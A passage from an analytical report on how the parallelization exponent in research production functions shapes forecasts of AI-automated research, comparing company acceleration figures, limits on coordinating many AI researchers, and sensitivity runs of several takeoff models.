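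This test is easy to run because it only requires rerunning old code, but it can overstate how much of the work could have been done in parallel. An improvement might work on the original program even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier result. The test can also understate this amount, because researchers with enough chips could have tested pairs of changes together and found two dependent improvements at once.

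### What companies' figures on acceleration measure

AI companies have published figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. Forecasters use these figures to set the starting point of their models, although none comes from varying the number of researchers. How to interpret the figures depends on λ.

Anthropic's employees merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to convert the eightfold increase into a gain in serial speed. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't speed up the other half, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

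The overall gain hardly depends on how well coding substitutes for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers with fast coding tools should shift their time to other tasks. To still produce eight times the code, they would have to code far more than eight times as fast (23 times at σ = 0.5). The two effects nearly cancel, so the overall gain is still about 2.8.

Verbose code is a bigger problem. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this, and for AI helping most with the least important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code of little value. Kwa settled on about 2.5, although others at METR disagreed.

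### The fourfold gain at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a larger and more disputed figure, a fourfold productivity gain based on a staff survey. But it put the effect on the overall pace of AI progress well below a doubling, and estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post for the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, Greenblatt objected that the system card did not make clear what "productivity" meant. It could mean that staff would be equally productive without AI if they all worked four times as fast, which Greenblatt calls a fourfold serial labor acceleration. It could mean that Anthropic would do as well without AI if it had four times as many similar employees. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have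 taken four times as long by hand, including some that nobody would have bothered to do that way.

Greenblatt's own guess for the serial gain was about 1.55. A true serial gain of four would have moved Greenblatt's median date for an Automated Coder from four years away to 1.3 years away. Under Greenblatt's formula, the same gain would make software research 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast with experiment compute fixed. Software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would require a serial gain of 5.3, whereas Anthropic's statement implies a productivity gain of about 40.

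Anthropic's reported fourfold gain and Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 are compatible if Anthropic's number describes parallel labor. At λ = 0.45, having 40 times as many workers is equivalent to working 5.3 times as fast, and a fourfold gain in parallel labor is equivalent to a serial gain of 1.9. At λ = 0.7, the equivalent serial gain would be 2.6, and matching Greenblatt's guess would require a λ of 0.32. But there is no public evidence that the employees were thinking of extra colleagues, and loosely worded answers could produce the same gap.

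Employees may also overestimate how much AI speeds them up. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that people who have just received a better model think of the tasks it has sped up most, and not yet of the slow tasks that now hold them back. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail. In its own larger survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since someone can finish many more tasks without producing much more of value.

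Randomized comparisons avoid some of these problems. In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This speedup is for one person working with AI, so no parallelization penalty applies to it. However, it compares two AI models, and the speedup over working without AI could be much larger.

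A company's overall pace is an even less direct measure of λ, because staff, chips and AI all improve at the same time. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

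### Where the values in use come from

Forecasters and economists have used different values for the parallelization exponent, but only the one in *GATE* comes directly from data on software research, and those data describe a single chess engine.

| λ | Where it appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bloom and colleagues, main results | Judgment: a simplifying convention |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Analogy with research in the wider economy |
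| 0.7 | Full Takeoff Model | Judgment: the study cited for it gives much lower values |
| 0.7 up to 4,000 staff, then 0.3 | *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* | Judgment |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | Judgment: they know of no good evidence |
| About 0.5, on coding labor only | AI Futures Model | Mostly judgment |
| 0.4 | Greenblatt's harsh case | Analogy with human software teams |
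| 0.4 for labor, 0.14 for spending | *GATE* | Data on Stockfish, plus an assumption about how much labor money buys |
| About 0.2, including labor's weight | Kwa's eight-parameter model | Judgment |

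## Can one constant exponent hold for millions of AI researchers?

Nobody has measured λ with anywhere near as many researchers as AI could supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that number by dividing the text a company's chips can produce in a day by the text a day of research takes. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and AI models write about 500,000 tokens when they spend up to eight hours on research tasks. This gives an estimate of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if AI as good as human experts costs no more to run than today's models.

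Suppose a laboratory replaces 1,000 human researchers with 20 million equally able AIs. With an exponent of λ = 0.7, the 20,000-fold increase in labor makes progress about 1,000 times as fast, so the laboratory would do a year's research every nine hours. With 5.5 billion AIs, a year's research would take ten minutes. A constant exponent makes each extra researcher less useful than the last, but it puts no upper limit on the speed of research.

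It is hard to believe that one constant exponent holds for millions of AI researchers, even in a laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Chan and colleagues use the standard equation in their own calculations but concede that it may fail with so much labor, because economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year and some problems have to be solved in sequence.

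### Parallelization technology

Trammell's companion paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, adds parallelization technology as another input to research. This is anything that lets people or AIs divide research, work on the parts at the same time, coordinate, and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's software for running teams of agents.

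The scarcer of the two inputs sets the amount of useful research effort. If P is the largest research input that a laboratory can use at once with its present tools, the standard equation becomes

rate of progress = θ × min(R, P)^λ × A^(1−β)

If P is a million researchers, the other 19 million in the laboratory above add nothing, and progress is 126 times as fast as with 1,000 people instead of about 1,000 times as fast. But P can rise, because better tools, including better robots, might one day let the factory rebuild itself very quickly. The limit therefore reflects today's tools and is not necessarily physical.

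Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. This is plausible partly because the number of researchers used to grow slowly, which gave people time to develop better ways of working together. According to Chan and colleagues, the US researcher population took seven decades to grow 100-fold, whereas AI researchers could multiply by that much in months or years. An automated laboratory would then have to develop better ways of organizing its researchers much faster than people did.

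### Why a laboratory can't do everything at once

Trammell shows that even with a huge number of chips, a laboratory could not come close to running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with current technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

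A real laboratory has to choose its experiments. Their serial depth and the need to coordinate researchers then limit how much it can do in parallel. Some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. A million AI researchers also have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread themselves over the promising directions and fit their findings together. Faster thinking speeds up this coordination but doesn't shorten a training run.

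Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when AIs replace people, because new copies can start with everything that existing copies know. There would still be a finite limit on how many AI researchers a laboratory could use, and a growing population could eventually reach it. How soon depends on how fast the limit rises. Suppose that, after automation, a laboratory could use ten times as many AI researchers as it has, and that its number of researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. If the limit stayed fixed, the laboratory would reach it after 3.3 doublings of software efficiency. If the limit rose by 0.85 doublings for each doubling of software efficiency, that would take 22 doublings. Davidson and Houlden's median simulation has about 25 doublings in the first year, so with a limit rising at that rate, a tenfold margin might last through most of the takeoff.

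### Three possible outcomes

Once a laboratory has reached the limit, Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. The limit then causes no delay, and the standard result holds.
- It improves more slowly than that, but fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

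We can work through these cases numerically using the example laboratory from the first section (λ = 0.7, β = 0.5). Suppose the laboratory reaches the limit just as AI takes over, and the first doubling of software takes a month. Let κ (kappa) be the number of times P doubles for each doubling of software.

| | κ | Pace after 10 doublings of software | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
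|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 or more | 4 times | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |
| Slower explosion | 0.85 | 1.9 times | 7.6 months | 11.5 months |
| No sustained acceleration | 0.71 | Unchanged | 10 months | 20 months |

Progress accelerates only if κ exceeds β/λ, which is 0.71 here. At κ = 0.5, each doubling would take 11% longer than the last. Trammell words this condition as parallelization technology having to improve faster than the technological frontier. In the standard equation, it must improve faster than the rise in research effort needed to keep growth steady.

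Infinitely many doublings would take under eight months in the first of these cases, about 16 months in the second and forever in the third. But the time needed for the first thousandfold improvement differs by less than a factor of two across the three cases. A laboratory that fails to sustain acceleration could still improve its software a thousandfold in ten months, if the first doubling really takes only one month.

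Trammell's model also changes how to interpret estimates of r, the returns to research. If r is below 1, software progress on fixed chips still won't explode. If r is above 1, progress may or may not explode, because we can't infer what happens when researchers are abundant from data from a period when they were scarce. Nobody has estimated κ for AI research, but the experiments that Trammell proposes, described in the previous section, would be a first step.

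### Other ways for returns to diminish

A limit like P leaves the exponent unchanged until the laboratory reaches it and then drops it to zero. More gradual declines are also possible. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which thanks Trammell for the idea, replaces the power law with a logarithm:

growth rate of technology = θ × ln(R)

This represents the study's idea that AI researchers would take the most easily divided tasks first. Eventually almost nothing would be left to do but wait for experiments that have to run one after another. The logarithm never levels off, but each tenfold increase in labor adds the same amount to the pace instead of multiplying it.

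*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a constant λ of 0.75 in its main calculation, where a ten-million-fold increase in research effort over a decade brings more than 300 years of technological progress. If a logarithm replaces this power law and matches its exponent of 0.75 at today's level of effort, the same increase raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or about 13-fold. The power law would raise it about 180,000-fold. Both figures ignore the growing difficulty of research. The paper's central claim, a century of progress in a decade, requires a tenfold increase in the growth rate, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the case for this is no longer clear with a logarithm.

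Amdahl's formula gives a stricter ceiling. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to science as a whole. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, science progresses only 1.65 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67.

The table compares four curves. In each of them, a 1% increase in today's labor raises the pace by 0.7%.

| Increase in research labor | Power law (λ = 0.7) | Hard ceiling at 100 times today's labor | Logarithm | Amdahl's formula, 30% fixed |
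|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 25 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 16,000 | 25 | 11 | 3.3 |

These curves would be very hard to tell apart in a study that doubled the size of a research team, but at a million times today's labor they differ by a factor of nearly 5,000. Better data on small teams would therefore improve the estimate of λ without much improving a forecast for millions of AI researchers.

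The choice of curve matters more than some well-supported corrections to λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent parallelization penalty to the falling average ability of human researchers. Removing that half would raise λ from 0.75 to about 0.88 for AI copies. The gain from a millionfold increase in labor would then rise from about 32,000-fold to 180,000-fold under the power law, but only from 11-fold to 13-fold under the logarithm.

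Replacing the power law with a logarithm also makes serial speed more important. In the scenario with 30 copies at 30 times normal speed, applying the power law only to the copies gave a figure 2.8 times as high as applying it to all 900 researchers' worth of labor. With the logarithm, the two figures are 101 and 5.8, a ratio of nearly 18. In both cases, the higher figure assumes that experiments speed up too.

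A logarithm can also stop the feedback loop from accelerating. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. If ideas never got harder to find, software would follow a curve that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes as faster than exponential but never reaching infinity in finite time. If ideas do get harder to find, the acceleration ends. With β = 0.5 and a starting exponent of 0.7, the pace of progress peaks about 5% above its initial level, before software has doubled. The power law with the same starting values would keep accelerating. A laboratory that had already multiplied its labor a thousandfold would start with an exponent of only 0.12. Its progress would start 5.8 times as fast as before the increase in labor but slow from the beginning.

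### Research as a tree of dependent steps

These curves are convenient formulas that nobody derived from how research steps depend on each other. The commenter who suggested modeling research as a tree of dependent steps wanted to derive a curve this way. Computer scientists analyze parallel programs similarly, using the total work and the longest chain of dependent steps.

Suppose a project has 1,000 steps that each take one researcher a day, and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order is 50. One researcher needs 1,000 days and ten need at least 100. No number of researchers can finish in under 50 days, so adding researchers can speed up the project at most 20-fold. Going from five researchers to ten can nearly halve the time, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 changes nothing. The exponent therefore starts near 1 and falls to zero as researchers are added, much as it did in the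 experiment where four AI agents far outperformed one but eight did little better than four. Doubling the researchers' speed would still cut the minimum time from 50 days to 25.

Extra researchers can also try several approaches to the same step. Suppose each approach takes anywhere from 10 to 50 days, with every length equally likely. A single attempt takes 30 days on average. If nine teams each try a different approach, the quickest takes 14 days on average, but even a million teams couldn't finish in under 10 days. If all the teams are copies of one AI with the same ideas, they might all try the same approach and still take 30 days on average.

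A laboratory works on many projects at once, and some are easier to divide than others. As it adds researchers, the projects with long chains of sequential steps stop benefiting first, and the rest follow later. Total output would then flatten gradually, more like a logarithmic curve than one with a hard ceiling. Parallelization technology changes the dependency trees, for example when a simulator lets researchers run steps in parallel instead of in order.

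Nobody knows the tree in advance, because researchers discover which steps they need as they go, and a failed experiment may add new ones. A tree drawn afterward from successful results would leave out most of the failures.

### How long does each round of improvement take?

Ord reaches a related limit without counting researchers. AI can only improve itself in rounds, with each system building a better one that then starts the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Standard equations treat improvement as continuous, so they don't distinguish larger gains per round from shorter rounds.

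Whether progress could, in theory, become infinite in finite time depends on whether rounds of research can keep getting shorter without limit. If successive rounds took half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth and so on, infinitely many would fit into one year, and even a fixed gain per round would add up to infinity. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, so the year's total progress is finite as long as the gain from each round is finite.

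More researchers can make each round more productive, and they can shorten it to the extent that its steps run in parallel. Beyond that, only faster steps can shorten a round. Ord describes a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, in which a fixed number of AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

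Ord thinks generation times will probably have a minimum. Replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this is a small part of research, and the possible improvements would soon run out. If generations reach a minimum length and each one improves AI by the same percentage, the acceleration ends and progress becomes exponential, as in Trammell's case without sustained acceleration. Progress could still be extremely fast. One-month generations that each double software efficiency would improve it about 4,000-fold in a year.

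### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is that no forecast depends on what an infinite number of researchers could do. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and notes that a model can describe much of a takeoff well before it breaks down. On this view, a limit matters only if a laboratory reaches it early.

But forecasters apply the power law to very large increases in labor. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months if no other bottlenecks emerged. Their calculation covers nine doublings of software, which multiply the number of AI researchers by 512. They set λ at 1.40, an average of estimates from three fields, so ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. For the reason given in the previous section, an exponent above 1 can't be right for parallel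 labor alone. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but lengthens the 17 months to about 32. If there were a binding limit and no sustained acceleration, progress would never become ten times as fast.

Eth and Davidson examined two main obstacles to an explosion: fixed computing power and the time needed to train each new system. Retraining is one kind of serial delay, but neither obstacle covers the difficulty of coordinating millions of researchers.

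Davidson's earlier suggestion, to run fewer copies at higher speed, helps more if there is a hard limit on how many researchers can be coordinated than if the exponent is constant. Suppose again that a laboratory has the chips for 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only a million. It could run a million at 20 times normal speed. If everything else sped up as well, progress would be about 2,500 times as fast as with the original 1,000 people, compared with 126 times if the surplus chips sat idle. If fixed delays took up a tenth of the elapsed time, the 20-fold speed would yield only a sevenfold gain, for a total of about 870 times. The lower efficiency of chips at high speeds would reduce the gain further.

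Trammell agrees that AI could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could develop better research taste much faster than people do. They presumably wouldn't leave a laboratory to start a competitor, and in some growth models, preventing such departures would help technological progress enormously. Greater variety within AI teams could help too.

Improvements in ability may matter more than the standard equation implies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, despite having similar brains and education. AI could also train for the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics that is five years old. If a laboratory could not use any more AIs, doubling the value of each AI's work would still double the laboratory's pace. However, the better AIs would have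 to wait for any experiment whose result they couldn't predict.

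## How strongly does projected takeoff speed depend on these choices?

A small calculation can show how much a forecast depends on λ, on the treatment of speed and on experiment compute. It starts when AI takes over research and asks how long software then takes to become a thousand times more efficient on the same chips. The growth rate of software, g, follows

g = g₀ × K^λ × A^(λ − β)

Here g₀ is the growth rate before automation, K is the initial jump in research labor, and A is software efficiency, which starts at 1. As software improves, the same chips run more AI researchers, so labor at any moment is K × A. The exponent λ applies to this whole product, and the growing difficulty of research contributes a factor of A^(−β).

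Suppose software triples every year before automation, so g₀ is ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. If there are 30 AI systems per human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, K is 30 × 30 = 900. Let r be 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central value. Since r = λ/β, the exponent λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r), or λ/6.

A small gain in software, dA, takes a time of dA/(g × A). Adding up these times from A = 1 to A = 1,000 gives

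time = [1 − 1000^(−λ(1 − 1/r))] / [g₀ × K^λ × λ(1 − 1/r)]

At λ = 0.7, the jump in labor makes progress 900^0.7, or about 117, times as fast. Software therefore starts out growing at a rate of 1.1 × 117, or about 128, per year, doubling about every two days. The exponent λ(1 − 1/r) is 0.117, so the numerator is 0.553 and the denominator is 128 × 0.117, or about 15. Dividing gives 0.037 years, or about 13 days. The same gain takes 121 days at λ = 0.4 and a day and a half at λ = 1.

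Most of the speed comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop. If progress stayed at 117 times its old pace, the thousandfold gain would still take only about 20 days. Even with r at 0.8, which makes progress slow down from the start, the gain would take 38 days. Cutting λ from 0.7 to 0.4 delays this gain more than switching from an accelerating process to a decelerating one.

*Takeoff speeds report* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If research has any diminishing returns, each doubling of AI's cognitive output takes more than half as long as the one before, so the pace rises gradually once AI does all the research. A sudden change has to come mainly from the transition to full automation, when the amount of research labor jumps. The effect of λ on that jump is therefore especially important.

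### Counting speed separately

The calculation so far counts 30 copies working at 30 times normal speed as 900 ordinary researchers. If the exponent λ applies only to the number of copies, the initial boost is 30 × 30^λ instead of 900^λ.

| λ | Initial boost, speed inside the exponent | Time for a thousandfold gain | Initial boost, speed outside it | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
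| 0.4 | 15 times | 121 days | 117 times | 16 days |
| 0.7 | 117 times | 13 days | 324 times | 4.9 days |
| 1 | 900 times | 1.5 days | 900 times | 1.5 days |

The choice of λ changes the projection 80-fold when the exponent applies to serial speed as well as parallel labor, and about tenfold when speed has its own term outside the exponent. Forecasters who use a separate speed term therefore have less reason to worry about the exact value of λ.

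The right-hand columns still assume that later software gains add copies, not speed. If a laboratory could use every later gain to make the same 30 copies think faster, the three times would be 4.2, 2.3 and 1.5 days, and λ would hardly matter. Chips limit how freely a laboratory can trade copies for speed, so the truth probably lies between these cases.

### Limiting what labor can add

Now suppose that experiments are scarce, and that no amount of labor can make progress more than ten times as fast as the old staff would have made it at the same level of difficulty. At λ = 0.7, the initial jump alone would give a boost of 117, so the laboratory reaches the limit on the first day. The growth rate becomes g₀ × 10 × A^(−β), with β = 0.583, and the time for a thousandfold gain is

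time = (1000^β − 1) / (10 × g₀ × β)

Dividing 55.2 by 6.4 gives 8.6 years instead of 13 days. Counting serial speed separately doesn't change the result, because a boost of 324 reaches the same limit.

The software gain takes 8.6 years in this calculation, compared with 6.3 years at the old pace of tripling every year. Before automation, laboratories kept up that pace by adding staff and chips as research got harder. Here, neither more labor nor more chips can offset the growing difficulty. Progress starts at ten times the old pace, and the first tenfold gain takes only about five months, but by the end progress has slowed to less than a fifth of the old pace.

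| Limit on labor's boost, at λ = 0.7 | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.6 years |
| 100 times | 10 months |
| 1,000 times | 36 days |
| None | 13 days |

The AI Futures Model's 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times the present pace, which includes both of the first two rows. A hard limit understates the effect of scarce experiments at first, because added labor helps fully until research reaches the limit. A CES function approaches its ceiling gradually, so it would give a smaller boost on the first day.

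### Changing λ with β fixed or with r fixed

The calculation holds r at 1.2, so a lower λ comes with a lower β. A forecaster could instead hold β at 0.583 and let r change, which would give a different estimate of how λ affects takeoff speed.

| λ | No limit, r fixed | No limit, β fixed | Limit of 10, r fixed | Limit of 10, β fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 121 days | 304 days | 2.5 years | 8.6 years |
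| 0.7 | 13 days | 13 days | 8.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 1 | 1.5 days | 20 hours | 34 years | 8.6 years |

With β fixed, lowering λ to 0.4 reduces r to 0.69. Extra researchers help less, but problems get harder as quickly as before, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If r is fixed instead, problems also get harder more slowly, which offsets part of the loss.

When r is fixed, the limit on labor reverses the effect of λ. All three values of λ produce a boost above 10 on the first day, so a higher λ brings no benefit, but it still raises β, which makes every later gain harder. With r fixed, a higher λ (a lighter parallelization penalty) therefore speeds up or slows down takeoff depending on what the model assumes about experiments.

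Davidson and Houlden defend holding r fixed. Their best evidence is the ratio of software growth to research input growth, which determines r. If that ratio implies r is 2 and a forecaster draws a high value for the parallelization exponent, β must also be high for the model to match past growth.

That reasoning works when the forecaster is unsure about λ for researchers in general, but less well when λ differs between people and AI. Suppose λ is 0.5 for human researchers and r is 1.2 in human data, so that β is 0.42. If AI copies coordinate better and have a λ of 0.7, problems don't become harder as a result, so the forecaster should keep β at 0.42, which raises r to 1.68 for AI research. The forecaster should also hold β fixed when applying the arguments about rising salaries and falling talent, which likewise suggest a different λ for AI copies.

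### What the calculation leaves out

A thousandfold gain in a day and a half isn't believable, because a large training run alone takes longer. The calculation omits training runs, experiments that must happen in order, and any limit on how far software can improve. It also uses the same value of λ even as labor grows to 900,000 times its original level, far beyond any data.

Some omissions make the projected takeoff slower. The calculation keeps the stock of chips fixed, and AI researchers never acquire better research taste. But it also assumes that the 900-fold jump happens overnight. In practice, weaker AI systems would have made some of the easy discoveries beforehand, spreading the acceleration over a longer period. The numbers are useful for comparing assumptions, but not as forecasts.

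### The Full Takeoff Model

Published tests of the Full Takeoff Model find a much smaller effect of λ, mostly because they measure something else. The reviewer who argued for a heavier parallelization penalty reran the model with the exponent at 0.1 instead of 0.7 and everything else unchanged. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, an exchange between the reviewer and a commenter, compares the effect under several sets of assumptions:

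| Other settings | Date of full automation at λ = 0.7 | Delay at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2027 | 2 years |
| The commenter's own | not given | 3 years |
| Best guess | 2040 | 5 years |
| Conservative | not given | More than 5 years |

The commenter thought "a few years" would be a fairer headline than five, and the reviewer agreed to specify that five years applies to the best-guess settings. The reviewer also pointed out that the delay is naturally shorter when full automation comes sooner. But the delay is proportionally larger in the aggressive case. Counting from 2023, when the model came out, the time until full automation grows by half in that case, from four years to six, compared with less than a third under the best-guess settings, from 17 years to 22.

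In the small calculation above, with r fixed and no limit on labor, the same change in λ increases the time needed for a thousandfold gain about 80-fold, from 13 days to three years. The date of full automation is less sensitive to λ because much of the progress toward it comes from spending more on chips, which needs no researchers, and because AI does only a small share of the research for most of the period before that date.

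These delays are all in the date of full automation, which is also when takeoff ends by Davidson's definition. A five-year delay slows takeoff only by the part that arises after AI can automate 20% of tasks, which could be all, some or none of the five years.

*Takeoff speeds report* explains how a lower λ can delay progress even before AI does much research. Fitting the model to past data with a lower λ gives a higher estimate of how much technology improves with each doubling of effective research. The two changes cancel, so the model predicts the same long-run growth from the same growth in spending. But when spending starts growing faster, technology takes longer to catch up if λ is lower.

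The lag is inversely proportional to λ. In the earlier example, annual growth in hardware research spending jumps from 5% to 17%. Hardware progress then takes about eight years to reach twice its old pace if λ is 1, about 12 years if λ is 0.7, and about 21 years if λ is 0.4. Progress eventually reaches the same pace in all three cases, but a takeoff could be over before then.

The reviewer's test may have measured more than this lag, depending on whether the program adjusts the other returns parameter, k, when a user lowers the exponent. If the program raises k to match past data, the test resembles the calculation with r fixed. If it leaves k unchanged, the test is closer to the calculation with β fixed and also includes a permanent loss of research productivity.

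#### The allowance for serial speed

The Full Takeoff Model has no separate term for serial speed, but one of its starting values allows for it. *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that AI researchers get 60 times as much done for their computing power as a simple comparison with the human brain would suggest. A factor of three comes from never sleeping or taking time off, a factor of two from better motivation and a factor of ten from serial speed.

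The tenfold allowance is the advantage that one AI working 1,000 times as fast as a person has over 1,000 people. The usual equation gives this advantage as 1,000^(1 − λ), which is ten when λ is two-thirds.

However, the model counts this allowance as extra labor and then applies the exponent λ to it. At λ = 0.7, ten times the labor makes progress only five times as fast. To capture the full advantage of speed, the allowance would have to be 1,000^((1 − λ)/λ), or about 19. The difference is modest at 0.7 but enormous at 0.1, where a thousandfold speedup makes progress 500 times as fast as a thousand copies would. If a forecaster lowers λ to 0.1 and leaves the allowance at ten, the model counts that advantage as a 26% gain in pace. The reviewer's delays are therefore probably too long for AI researchers who think very fast.

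#### How much depends on AI research at all

Davidson also tested what happens if AI contributes nothing to research or the economy. The results roughly show how much takeoff speed depends on AI labor, whatever the exponent. The table shows how many years it takes to go from 20% to 100% automation of economic tasks, and how many times longer the transition takes without AI's contribution.

| Time until AI can do everything | Other settings | Years without AI's help | Years with it | Ratio | Ratio for research tasks |
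|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Best guess | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Medium | Aggressive | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Medium | Best guess | 14.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Medium | Conservative | 46.5 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Long | Best guess | 63.6 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

(These figures are from the longer report. The figure of about 12 years without AI's help, given earlier, is from Davidson's summary.)

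Removing AI's help lengthens takeoff by a factor of 1.5 to 4.5. Moving from the aggressive to the conservative settings in the medium scenario lengthens it about 70-fold for economic tasks. The second comparison changes many parameters at once, including how much more training compute AI needs for all tasks than for 20% of them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

Epoch AI describes its ranking of the parameters by importance, in which λ came third for takeoff speed, as superficial. The 10,000 random runs vary everything together, so they show the range of outcomes but not how much each parameter contributes to it. They also show that the answer depends on how one measures takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before it first doubles in a single year. By that test, takeoff is slow in 74% of runs when the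 median training requirement is about 10^36 operations, and in 49% when it is about 10^31.

Newer data moved the projected date of full automation by roughly ten years, compared with five for the reviewer's cut in λ from 0.7 to 0.1. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the Full Takeoff Model's date moves from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s once the model includes the faster growth in computing power and algorithms since 2023.

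λ matters much more for the period after full automation. A footnote in *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which AI suddenly provides about a thousand times as many software researchers, so software doubles in under a day instead of two years. That result requires a λ of 1. With the model's own value of 0.7, the first doubling would take about six days, and with 0.4 it would take about a month and a half.

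### Davidson and Houlden's variations

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation after full automation, so their results concern only the speed of what follows. They changed three parameters one at a time: the initial speedup, r, and the distance to the limits of software. Doubling the initial speedup halves the length of the whole explosion and doubles its maximum pace, because the model calculates every later doubling time as a multiple of the first.

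They published no such test for p, the exponent that combines λ with the discount for fixed experiment compute, but its effect can be calculated from the equations. At r = 2.5, the pace of progress doubles after every five or six doublings of software if p is 0.3, about 11 if p is 0.15, and about three if p is 0.6.

In a run with the other parameters at their medians, even this fourfold range in p changes the first year's progress by less than a tenth in either direction. A higher p speeds up both the acceleration while r is above 1 and the slowdown once r has fallen below 1. Both happen within the first year of the median run, and the effects nearly cancel. The value of p matters more in runs where r starts high and stays above 1 for longer.

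Most of λ's influence comes through the initial speedup. The simulation draws this speedup and p separately. In the simple economic model, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the speedup from 11 to 21, which would make the whole explosion about twice as fast. If the exponent λ also applied to speed, the same change would raise the speedup from 3.9 to 15 and make the explosion about four times as fast.

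The probabilities given earlier come from varying all four parameters together. By a rough calculation, those simulations give about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden believe that a more sophisticated way of sampling the parameters wouldn't change these results much, because the uncertainty about the values themselves is much larger. That may be true of the overall range, but it doesn't show how much the forecast would change if someone measured λ.

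### The AI Futures Model's exponents

The AI Futures Model uses the same equations for both periods, so changing one exponent can affect the date of full automation and the speed of takeoff differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the forecast into three stages. The first ends with the automation of coding, the second with AI that matches the best human researchers in research taste, and the third with superintelligence.

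The formula for experiment throughput shows where each value matters. The table compares today's AI help, equivalent to 1.8 times as much coding labor, with much larger increases, holding research taste fixed. In the standard version, the exponent on coding labor is 0.5, the exponent on compute is 0.65, σ is 0.87 and the ceiling with unlimited labor is 20.

| Version | 1.8 times the coding labor | 100 times the coding labor | 100 times the coding labor and 100 times the chips |
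|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.11 | 2.1 | 15 |
| Labor exponent 0.3 | 1.07 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Labor exponent 0.7 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 22 |
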